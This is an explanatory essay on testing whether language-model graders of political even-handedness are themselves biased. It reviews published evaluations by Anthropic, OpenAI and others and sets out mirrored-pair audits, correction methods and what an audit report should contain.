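AI developers now publish scores for how evenly their models treat the political left and right. Another language model, the grader, assigns most of these scores, and developers have checked their graders mainly by comparing them with other graders.

### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced Paired Prompts, an evaluation that sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions. It has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses on three measures:

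- **Even-handedness:** whether the two responses are similarly helpful.
- **Opposing perspectives:** how much a response acknowledges counterarguments and uncertainty, from 1 to 5.
- **Refusals:** how far a response declines the request, also from 1 to 5.

According to the documentation for the code (Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*), the grader scores even-handedness by comparing the two responses and choosing one of three verdicts: A is better, B is better, or they are similarly helpful. The grader judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, creative writing on originality and execution, and explanations on thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5.

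In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for political even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. These models are now several generations old, but a later Anthropic system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) still has a section on the subject.

The even-handedness score does not show which response the grader preferred. If a model scores 90 per cent, the other 10 per cent of pairs could all favour the left, all favour the right, or be evenly split. The other two measures average both responses in a pair, so they do not show which side's requests the model refused or hedged more often.

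A directional bias in the grader can still change the score. Suppose the grader counts a pair of responses as even-handed if its ratings differ by less than 1 point, and it overrates left-leaning responses by 0.5 points. If one model's left-leaning responses are 0.8 points better than its right-leaning ones, the grader rates them 1.3 points apart and counts the pair as uneven. If another model's right-leaning responses are better by the same 0.8 points, the grader rates them only 0.3 points apart and counts the pair as even-handed.

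### What agreement between the graders shows

To check its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade responses to 250 of the prompt pairs. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 about whether the responses were even-handed for 94 per cent of the pairs, and with GPT-5 for 92 per cent. Human graders agreed with one another 85 per cent of the time in a similar comparison.

These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because most pairs are even-handed and graders would often agree by chance. The six models' even-handedness scores average about 90 per cent, and two graders that labelled pairs "even-handed" at random at that rate would agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76 with Opus 4.1 and 0.55 with GPT-5. Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and considers the human agreement rate a better benchmark than the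 raw percentages.

High agreement between graders does not establish invariance, and this comparison also ignores direction. If one grader prefers the left-leaning response and another prefers the right-leaning one, they count as agreeing because both rated the pair uneven. Anthropic also correlated the overall scores that the graders gave the models. For even-handedness, the correlation between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders was 0.86, but these scores also omit direction.

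The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of responses even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, or when both were helpful but one had clearly better evidence and structure. Claude called these pairs uneven. Anthropic suggests that Claude gives more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two responses are comparable in substance and presentation.

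The graders may differ in strictness, with GPT-5 marking a pair as uneven only when the imbalance is larger. The difference could also be directional, if Llama 4 usually gave one side the weaker response and the two graders treat that side differently. To find out, an auditor would need to sort the disputed pairs by which side got the weaker response.

Other researchers have reused the prompts with different graders. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade models trained on responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and warned that the grader might favour the style of a related model. Such a preference could raise a model's scores without favouring either political side.

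### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking scores the responses from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

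OpenAI wrote reference responses to show what an objective answer looks like, and used them to check the grader's accuracy while refining its instructions. Even these responses did not score zero under the strict rubric. GPT-5's scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of the earlier models; GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias.

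Charged liberal questions made responses less objective than charged conservative ones did, across all the model families tested. The models may react more to liberal questions, but the grader may also be quicker to penalise a left-leaning slant, and the liberal questions may be more provocative. It is hard to say, for example, which of the two immigration questions is more charged. The liberal one mentions "racist border militarization" and dying children, while the conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

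*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, which used survey data instead of a grader, found an asymmetry in the other direction. Models' answers shifted about eight times as far for a conservative Republican as for a progressive Democrat. The models started on the left and had little room to move further left, so this does not contradict OpenAI's result. But it shows that opposite political cues can have very unequal effects, so an evaluator can't tell from a gap alone whether the grader caused it.

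The reference responses could help separate these explanations. Suppose people find the reference responses to liberal and conservative questions equally objective, but the grader gives them average scores of 0.03 and 0.01 respectively (illustrative figures). The grader would then account for about 0.02 of any gap between the two kinds of question.

### A mirrored test with planted imbalances

An auditor can use planted differences to test a grader for direction, by weakening each side's response in turn and seeing whether the grader reacts equally:

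1. Take 200 pairs of left- and right-leaning responses that people have judged equally good.
2. Make a weakened copy of every response with the same fault, such as a missing piece of evidence. Have a politically balanced panel confirm that the fault is equally serious on both sides.
3. Show the grader three versions of each pair: both responses intact, only the right-leaning one weakened, and only the left-leaning one weakened.
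4. Show each version in both orders, which makes 1,200 comparisons.
5. Compare how often the grader prefers the intact response when the right is weakened and when the left is.

The table gives illustrative results for a grader with the three verdicts used in Paired Prompts, averaged over both orders.

| Version of the pair | Left better | Similar | Right better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 11% | 84% | 5% |
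| Right-leaning response weakened | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Left-leaning response weakened | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The grader detects the fault in 77 per cent of the right-leaning responses but 60 per cent of the left-leaning ones. If the two rates are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the 17-point difference is about 8 to 26 points. The grader therefore favours the left. A model that always weakened its right-leaning response would score 23 per cent for even-handedness, while one that always weakened its left-leaning response would score 40 per cent. The intact pairs show the same lean, but less clearly, because the grader rates most of them as similar.

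The order of the responses matters too:

| Order | Detects weakened right-leaning response | Detects weakened left-leaning response |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning response first | 84% | 50% |
| Right-leaning response first | 69% | 69% |

This grader is also biased toward whichever response comes first. An auditor who always put the right-leaning response first would find no political bias, because the two biases cancel out.

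The auditor should also plant faults of several sizes, because a fault that is too large or too small can hide the grader's bias. If the planted fault were twice as serious and the grader's judgements were normally distributed, this grader would detect it 99.6 per cent of the time on the right and 98.6 per cent on the left, so the same bias would barely show. A very small fault would have a similar effect, because the grader would call nearly every pair similar.

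The test also works for a grader that scores each response separately, such as the grader of policy arguments. The averages below are illustrative.

| Side | Intact | Weakened | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Right | 6.8 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The same fault lowers the scores of right-leaning arguments by 0.6 points more than those of left-leaning arguments. This result depends on the fault being equally serious on both sides, but not on the intact arguments being equally good, because each argument is compared with its own weakened copy. The drops alone would not reveal a grader that takes half a point off every right-leaning argument, intact or weakened, so the auditor should also report the gap in scores between the intact left-leaning and right-leaning arguments.

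The closest published procedure is in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). A model answers the same neutral request twice, once with instructions to slant the answer to the left and once to the right. A grader then checks whether the model resisted the instructions in each answer, and rates from 1 to 5 how distinguishable the two answers are. The paper uses this procedure to check training data, and the grader sees the instructions, which reveal the intended slant. An auditor could adapt the method by hiding the instructions from the grader and having people confirm that the two slants are equally strong.

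### The control texts in PoliticsBench

*PoliticsBench* puts models through political role-plays and scores their responses from −100 (right) to +100 (left). It uses three graders, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chosen because they differed in political lean in early tests. As a check, the graders scored three texts. The average score was +50.1 for a clearly left-leaning text, −62.3 for a clearly right-leaning one and +15.5 for a balanced one.

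The graders can evidently distinguish left-leaning texts from right-leaning ones. But the scores do not show whether the graders are biased, because nobody independently measured how far each text leans. The table gives two possible explanations for the scores, each assuming that the graders shift every score by the same amount.

| Assumption | Left-leaning text | Balanced text | Right-leaning text |
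|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | +50.1 | +15.5 | −62.3 |
| The balanced text is neutral, so the graders shift scores 15.5 points to the left | +34.6 | 0 | −77.8 |
| The partisan texts are equally extreme, so the graders shift scores 6.1 points to the right | +56.2 | +21.6 | −56.2 |

The last two rows imply opposite errors by the graders. Shifting all the scores by the same amount cannot make both the balanced text neutral and the partisan texts equally extreme, so either the texts are uneven or the graders' error varies along the scale.

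The paper concludes that the graders strongly penalise right-leaning responses. However, the scale measures political lean, not quality, so a score of −62.3 may only mean that the right-leaning text was more extreme. The graders also agreed closely on the balanced text, with a standard deviation of only 1.59 in their scores, but this agreement does not show that the text leaned left.

The size of the shift matters for the benchmark's results. Seven of the eight models tested had average scores between +24.8 and +38.6, and the eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8. If the graders shift every score 15.5 points to the left, the corrected averages are between +9.3 and +23.1 for the seven models and −23.3 for Grok. Estimating the shift would require many mirrored control texts that a politically balanced panel had rated for lean on the same scale.

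### Hiding the countries' names

*Poli-Bias* tests whether models analyse a conflict differently when two countries swap roles. Its main grader, Claude Opus 4.5, checks the two responses for five kinds of inconsistency, such as loaded wording and assignment of blame. The total score ranges from 0 to 15, and a higher score means less equal treatment. The grader also names the country that each inconsistency favours.

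Some of the inconsistency has nothing to do with the countries. When the researchers changed only the wording of the prompt's opening sentence, the average score was still 2.54, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries' roles. Without this placebo test, a reader might attribute the whole 3.78 to political bias.

The researchers replaced names, capitals, leaders and other identifying details with neutral labels in 1,050 pairs to see whether the grader was reacting to the countries' identities. This lowered scores by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 points for fictional countries. The 0.20-point difference, on a 15-point scale, is the small effect mentioned earlier.

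The direction of the verdicts changed more. The table includes only pairs where the grader found that the responses favoured one side, and shows how often that side was a given country.

| Country | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 78% | 50% |
| United States | 79% | 54% |
| South Korea | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine | 82% | 72% |

For 11 of 24 countries, the share moved closer to 50 per cent when the names were hidden. When the grader named a favoured country both times, it named the same one in 92 per cent of pairs, so outright reversals were uncommon. The researchers caution that the changes could reflect the grader's prior views or a legitimate use of knowledge about the countries. The number of pairs per country was also small. Still, the results show that a total score can stay almost the same while the direction of the verdicts changes, so an evaluation should report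 both.

Masking also has to be thorough. When the researchers replaced only the countries' names, the second grader, GLM-4.7, could still identify both countries in 45 per cent of active-conflict pairs, compared with 10 per cent under the fuller masking.

Averaging over both orders did not remove every odd preference. The grader rated responses as favouring one fictional country, Aurelia, over another, Ferrum, in 76 per cent of the pairs where it identified a favourite. The researchers suggest that the invented names may have connotations.

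### Graders with different political leans

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Four graders with different political leans (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated articles about 1,394 politicians from "strongly biased against" (−2) to "strongly biased in favour" (+2). The politicians' ideology scores came from experts' assessments of their parties, not from language models.

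| Grader | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% |

The graders differed greatly in strictness, but all four rated Wikipedia neutral more often. The gap was smallest for Grok, which could mean that Grok is lenient towards its own writing or that it distinguishes less between articles in general.

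The most reliable result comes from subtracting each politician's Grokipedia rating from the Wikipedia rating, which removes any grader bias against right-wing politicians that affects both articles equally. The difference fell by 0.23 points for each standard deviation that a politician's party was further to the economic right. Grokipedia therefore portrays right-wing politicians more favourably relative to Wikipedia, unless the graders respond differently to the two encyclopedias' styles.

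It is harder to say how each encyclopedia treats the right on its own, because the separate regressions adjust for each grader's general strictness but not for strictness that depends on a politician's ideology. Right-wing politicians received more favourable ratings in Grokipedia, by 0.22 points per standard deviation, while Wikipedia showed no significant relationship. This is some evidence against a general bias in the graders, since such a bias should appear in both encyclopedias. But a slant in Wikipedia could offset the graders' bias, and the paper cites earlier research that found Wikipedia mildly more negative about right-of-centre figures.

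Vlahos and colleagues argue that the ideological patterns cannot come from bias in the graders, because even Grok rates Grokipedia as more biased. This does not follow, because all four graders could share a bias, and they did not compare the graders' ratings with human ratings. Swapping the labels for the politician's name and party would test for a shared bias.

### Assuming that the grader's bias is stable

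Some studies accept that their graders may be biased but assume that the bias cancels out. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how 13 models' answers change when users reveal their political identity or opinion. Three graders scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers subtracted the score of an answer given without information about the user. They assumed that any bias in the graders was roughly the same in every condition:

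measured shift = real shift + (grader bias with the cue − grader bias without it)

The assumption is a claim of measurement invariance, with the experimental condition as the group. Comparing conditions removes a constant error, such as scoring every answer 1 point too far to the right, but it doesn't remove an error that depends on how far an answer leans, because political cues change how far answers lean.

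Suppose the graders score answers 0.2 points further right than people do when there is no cue, 0.9 points further right when the user is conservative, and 0.3 points further left when the user is progressive. The measured shift from the no-cue score would then be 0.7 points too large for conservative users and 0.5 points too large for progressive users. The graders would overstate how much the models accommodate both groups, by 0.2 points more for conservatives.

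The study's checks give some reason for concern. The graders' scores had rank correlations of at least 0.91 for answers without a cue, but the correlations for the shifts caused by identity and opinion together ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. Differences between two scores are usually noisier than the scores themselves, so the lower correlations do not prove that the bias changed. On 100 answers from the combined condition, the graders' average score correlated at 0.63 with human ratings. This is moderate agreement, but it does not establish whether the error is the same for left- and right-leaning answers. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the graders' scale could be asymmetric.

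The graders saw the answer but not the user's identity, which removes one source of bias. The study's main finding, that models responding strongly to identity tended to respond weakly to opinions, is also fairly robust to grader bias, because a distortion that affects all models alike would leave their ranking mostly unchanged. Comparisons between left and right depend more on the assumption that the graders' average error is the same in every condition. To test this, an auditor could have people rate answers from every condition and check whether the average difference between grader and human scores is the same in each.

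### Critics of model-graded neutrality

Some critics object to what these evaluations count as bias. OpenAI says bias appears mainly in response to emotionally charged prompts. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, disputes this and says it found bias with neutral questions, such as who was more responsible for the 2025 US government shutdown. OpenAI's evaluation also includes neutral questions and found little bias on them. But the group's question demanded a one-word answer before an explanation, which made it difficult for a model to give both sides.

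The format can matter a great deal. In a 2026 Washington Post test that limited answers to 30 words, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 per cent of the time and both sides 57 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test under different conditions.

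| Condition | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the style instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions on fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

A model could present both sides and still always recommend the left-leaning policy, so the critique also used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to grade the overall lean of each response. On the remaining questions, they rated 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's responses as at least somewhat left of centre, compared with 15.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's.

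When Fable 5 checked GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts, it agreed with 84.9 per cent of them. Most of the disagreements were over responses that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. Fable 5 was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to count these as presenting both sides. We can't tell whether Fable 5 is lenient in general or only when the right gets the weaker treatment, because few responses treated the left that way. The mirrored test would supply more responses of that kind.

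Another approach is to ask users whether they perceive bias. Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers propose using such perceptions to measure and reduce bias. This avoids relying on a model's judgement, but people may perceive an accurate answer as biased. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* raises this problem for evaluations in general.

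The developers acknowledge many of these limits. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias, that other measures could give quite different results, and that other graders might too. It also argues that an evaluation with too many requirements would fail almost every model, while one that only compared the lengths of responses would miss subtle bias. OpenAI says its five categories show what kind of bias occurs and when, which a single overall score would not. Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions, so outside auditors can plant imbalances and test graders for directional bias.

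## What to do with a grader that fails the test

A biased grader may still be good enough for some purposes. Before changing anything, the evaluator should work out whether the bias could change the decision that the scores feed into.

### When a bias changes the result

Suppose the grader takes 0.3 points off every right-leaning argument, and an evaluator uses it to rank two models. Suppose also that Model A's left-leaning and right-leaning arguments both deserve an average of 7.0, and Model B's both deserve 6.9.

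| Test | Right-leaning share, A / B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models argue both sides equally often | 50% / 50% | 6.85 | 6.75 |
| Each model chooses its side | 70% / 20% | 6.79 | 6.84 |

In the first test, both models lose 0.15 points and A stays ahead. In the second, A loses 0.21 points and B only 0.06, so B, the weaker model, ranks first. The false gap equals the bias multiplied by the difference between the two models' shares, here 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points, and it can reverse the ranking whenever the real difference is smaller. A balanced mix keeps the ranking correct, but a comparison of how well one model argues for each side is still off by the full 0.3 points.

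Unequal exposure to a bias also occurs in real rankings. In the MT-Bench data that Katoch and colleagues analysed, the grader seemed to prefer the answer shown second. Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while Llama-13B appeared first far more often than second. Correcting for position, length and family favouritism changed the order of about one pair of models in ten (a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the uncorrected ranking).

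A bias can also change who passes. Suppose both sides' arguments deserve an average of 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Pass mark | Left-leaning arguments that pass | Right-leaning arguments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.7% | 96.4% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| 9 | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The gap in pass rates is widest in percentage points when the pass mark is set at the average score, where most scores lie. But at a pass mark of 9, right-leaning arguments pass about 40 per cent less often than equally good left-leaning ones. This matters if the evaluator keeps only the best texts, for instance as training data.

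Choosing a single best answer is especially sensitive to small biases in the grader. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ranked several answers to each question and changed the order of the criteria in the grader's prompt. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the grader with the least average bias, the top answer changed for 21 to 38 per cent of the questions, because small shifts in individual scores are enough to reorder answers whose scores are close.

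### Remedies and their assumptions

| Remedy | Assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mask names and labels | The grader reacts to the label, not the content | Loss of information that the rubric may need |
| Rewrite or drop a criterion | The bias is confined to that criterion | Scores no longer comparable with earlier ones |
| Subtract the estimated bias | The bias is the same for all texts that get the correction | Enough matched pairs or human ratings for each topic |
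| Use a panel of graders | Their biases point in different directions | Several calls per text |
| Add human review | The reviewers are less biased than the grader | People's time |
| Replace the grader | Another grader is less biased on these texts | A new audit, and regrading of old texts |

Masking is the easiest remedy when a label swap has shown a bias. The evaluator should mask every text, because all three of Popov's graders gave his own documents higher average marks when the filename contained a person's name. Masking does not correct a bias against content, and it can remove information that a grader may legitimately use, as *Poli-Bias* showed in its test with hidden country names.

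If the bias affects only one criterion, the evaluator can make that criterion more specific. For example, "is civil" could become "does not insult a person or group". Dropping the civility criterion would remove the bias, but then a rude argument would score as well as a polite one.

### Subtracting an estimated bias

If matched pairs show that the grader favours the left by 0.3 points, the evaluator can add 0.3 to every right-leaning score. This works only if the bias is constant. In the illustrative table below, positive numbers favour the left.

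| Topic | Bias before correction | Bias after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Carbon taxes | 0.3 | 0 |
| Policing | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0 |

The average bias is now zero, but the grader is still biased on rent control, and its bias towards the right on policing has doubled. A model that gets mostly policing questions would be graded with less bias without the correction. Bias can also vary between texts on one topic, as in Popov's filename experiment, and no topic-level correction removes that variation.

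Correcting each topic separately requires more data. With 20 pairs per topic, the standard error of each estimate was 0.34 points in the worked case. If the true bias on a topic is 0.3 points, subtracting such a noisy estimate increases the error about 38 per cent of the time. The mixed model described earlier reduces this problem. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) describes the same approach for rubrics, where the estimate for a rubric with only five human-rated examples can draw on data from the others.

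Morandi's experiment also shows that correcting a grader's average score can leave individual scores wrong. The simulated grader's scores were 0.71 points too high on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two correction methods brought the average within 0.08 points of the reference scores, but even with 1,500 examples to learn from, individual scores were off by 0.32 to 0.36 points on average. Both methods assume that the examples resemble the texts whose scores are being corrected and that the grader does not change afterwards.

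*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a grader's confidence for many groups of answer pairs at once. One group might be all pairs in which one answer is longer. The grader gives its confidence that people would prefer the first of two answers. The method then adjusts this confidence to match how often people actually preferred that answer, within each group and range of confidence. In all 14 comparisons across five datasets, this reduced errors linked to position, length or model family more than a single overall correction did. Accuracy also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

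An auditor could define groups by political side and topic, but the method needs human preferences, reproduces any bias in them, and is less reliable for rare groups. The study also tested only choices between two answers, not scores.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that an evaluator without matched pairs or human ratings cannot use regression on the grader's verdicts to estimate a bias linked to a fixed feature of the texts, such as elaborate wording. From the verdicts alone, the evaluator can recover only the sum of a text's quality and the bonus for its wording. In 48 sets of real comparisons, every possible size of the bonus fitted equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

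The software still returns a "debiased" score, because the statistical model assumes that quality is unrelated to the feature. When better texts did tend to be more elaborate, the correction removed real quality differences from the scores. It started to do harm once the correlation between quality and wording passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. For political texts, the equivalent assumption is that both sides write equally well, but whether they do is often what the evaluator wants to find out.

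Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. One is to present the same content in two versions, as in a label swap. The other is to test the correction on a few texts of known quality and leave the scores uncorrected if it doesn't help.

### Retesting on new pairs

If an auditor estimates the average difference from a set of pairs and then subtracts it from those same pairs, the remaining average difference will always be exactly zero, whether or not the correction works. The auditor therefore needs to test the corrected grader on new pairs, preferably including some on new topics.

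The correction also includes the sampling error of the first audit. Suppose the bias is constant, and the auditor estimates it from 200 pairs and retests on 200 new ones, each time with a standard error of 0.106. The corrected grader would pass the equivalence test about 97 per cent of the time with a margin of 0.5 points, but only about one time in seven with a margin of 0.2.

Other remedies need a retest too. If an auditor tries ten graders that all have a true bias of 0.3 points, and their estimates have independent errors of the same size, the one that looks least biased will show a bias of only about 0.14 on average. On new pairs, its estimate will tend to return to 0.3. A remedy that works for one grader may fail for another. *Judging the Judges* found that length bias varied between model families and warns that a fix tuned to one provider's models may not transfer.

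### Panels of graders

Averaging graders reduces political bias only if their biases differ. Three graders with biases of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 points have an average bias of 0.2 points, but if all three favour the left by 0.3 points, so does their average. A panel can also be less accurate than its best member. In Kohli's study of nine models, the panel was right on 77.7 per cent of the items in one dataset, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right on 84.2 per cent. The first five graders provided 90 per cent of the panel's independent information.

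Panels can also favour particular models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test of four open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, all now several generations old. A grader from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total.

Comparing a grader's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers confuses favouritism with quality. The Qwen grader seemed to favour its own family by 16 percentage points because Qwen's answers were the best overall, while the Yi grader seemed neutral because Yi's answers were the weakest.

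Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers constant and compared the graders. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 49.7 per cent support, while the other three graders gave the same answers 42.1 per cent. By this measure, every family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from their own family's grader. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis did not reduce the effect. Graders gave more support to text that was more predictable to them, and accounting for this familiarity reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent.

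When one grader came from the same model family as one of the two competing models, 18.5 per cent of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel with all four families. Some of this difference comes from changing the panel at all, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2 to 13 per cent of outcomes. The researchers recommend that no competing model's family dominate the panel, and that evaluators report how the results change with the panel's membership.

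### Human review and replacement

Limiting human review to the affected texts saves money but can add a new bias. If people review only the right-leaning arguments, they score one side while the grader scores the other. If the reviewers are 0.4 points stricter than the grader, right-leaning arguments lose 0.4 points, which is more than the 0.3-point bias the review was meant to fix.

The evaluator should therefore send both sides' texts on the affected topics to the same reviewers. If it only matters whether a text passes, people can review just the texts that score close to the pass mark. With a pass mark of 6 and the distribution used above, about a quarter of the left-leaning texts and a similar share of the right-leaning texts score within half a point of the mark.

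Replacing the grader makes sense if the bias is large or varies too much to correct. A newer or more accurate model is not necessarily less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared graders on four datasets, and none was best on all of them. More accurate graders were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better ones, still changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the order changed. The evaluator has to regrade old texts with the new grader before comparing old and new results.

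### Bias-bounded evaluation

Bias-bounded evaluation, which Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, introduced in March 2026, limits how far an irrelevant change can move the published scores. The guarantee is

P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

Here D is a fixed batch of responses, and D′ is the same batch after a random irrelevant change to one response, such as new formatting. M gives the published scores. The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of scores, the square root of the sum of their squared differences. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, such a change moves the scores by a distance of more than 0.5 at most 1 per cent of the time.

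The method has three steps:

1. Grade the batch and many altered copies, and calculate the root-mean-square distance between their scores, Δ.
2. Pull all scores towards a central value, keeping only a fraction α of each score's distance from it. Choose α so that αΔ√(2/δ) is less than τ.
3. Add random, normally distributed noise to each score. A formula sets the largest standard deviation that the guarantee allows.

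Suppose Δ is 0.5 for a batch of 500 scores. With τ and δ as above, α has to be below about 0.07. If the evaluator sets α to 0.05, two responses that were 2 points apart end up 0.1 points apart, and the noise can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.004.

Most of the effect therefore comes from the shrinking, which does not make the grader more even-handed. A penalty of 0.3 points for one side becomes 0.015, but every real difference in quality shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same apart from the small noise.

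Feuer and colleagues tested the method with four graders on Arena-Hard Auto. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61 to 99 per cent with the original rankings, and the figure was above 80 per cent for most combinations of grader and bias. The method therefore preserves much of the original information, but the original rankings also contain the graders' biases.

The guarantee covers only the batch tested, and only biases that were measured or have no larger effect than those measured. An auditor could include label swaps among the irrelevant changes, but not a switch from a left-leaning argument to a right-leaning one, because that changes the content. The definition also considers changes to only one response at a time, whereas a political bias affects every text on one side. A grader could therefore meet the guarantee and still fail a test with mirrored pairs.

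### Bias in a grader's activations

*Inside the Unfair Judge*, a study from July 2026, looked for bias in graders' activations, the numbers a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. The researchers added irrelevant cues to answers to 4,500 questions, such as a claim that most reviewers disliked the answer or a note that an extremist had provided it. Negative notes about the author's social identity lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 0.94 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 10.

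In three open-weight models, the researchers compared activations with and without each cue and found that each kind of cue shifted them in a characteristic direction. Adding this shift to the activations for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased scoring, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score nearly back to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the direction itself influences the score.

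The activations also helped predict which answers would lose at least a point because of a cue. On three benchmarks not used in training, the predictor ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for a language model that read only the text. An evaluator could use such a predictor to choose texts for human review.

The researchers describe the changes to activations as a test of cause, "not a proposed debiasing method". They also did not test political arguments. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of commercial graders do not have. The texts in a mirrored pair differ in content, so subtracting the difference in their activations could remove information about argument quality along with the bias.

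### Contents of an audit report

An audit report should let another team repeat the test and check the conclusion. The table gives illustrative entries for the grader of policy arguments.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On ten American policy topics, the grader favours left-leaning arguments by 0.30 points out of 10 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.51) |
| Margin | 0.5 points; the users of the scores set it before grading; the 90% interval, 0.13 to 0.47, lies within it |
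| Texts | All 200 mirrored pairs, their templates and writers, and the panel's ratings |
| Grader | Exact model version, full prompt, settings, dates and every raw reply |
| Estimates by topic | Mean difference, interval and number of pairs for all ten topics, including those with no significant bias |
| Placebo pairs | 4 of 100 placebo sets gave a significant result |
| Planted differences | The audit estimated a planted bias of 0.50 points as 0.47 |
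| Exclusions | 6 of 206 pairs, which the panel had found unequal before grading |

If publishing the texts would let developers train on them, the auditor can instead publish a cryptographic hash of each text, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Popov recorded hashes of his four unpublished documents and offers the documents to other researchers on request.

Auditors need to set the rule for excluding a grader in advance. Awuni and colleagues left a fifth model, Falcon 40B, out of their main analysis because it declared a tie in 88.5 per cent of comparisons, against an average of 3.4 per cent for the others. They set the rule before calculating any bias, and they also reported results with Falcon included.

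The report should also say what happened to replies the software could not read. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, pairs of models debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But nobody can tell how much of that improvement came from the debate, because the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not save the raw replies or record the failures.

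Finally, the report should list the changes that would require a new audit, such as an update to the grader, an edited rubric, or a topic outside the ten tested.
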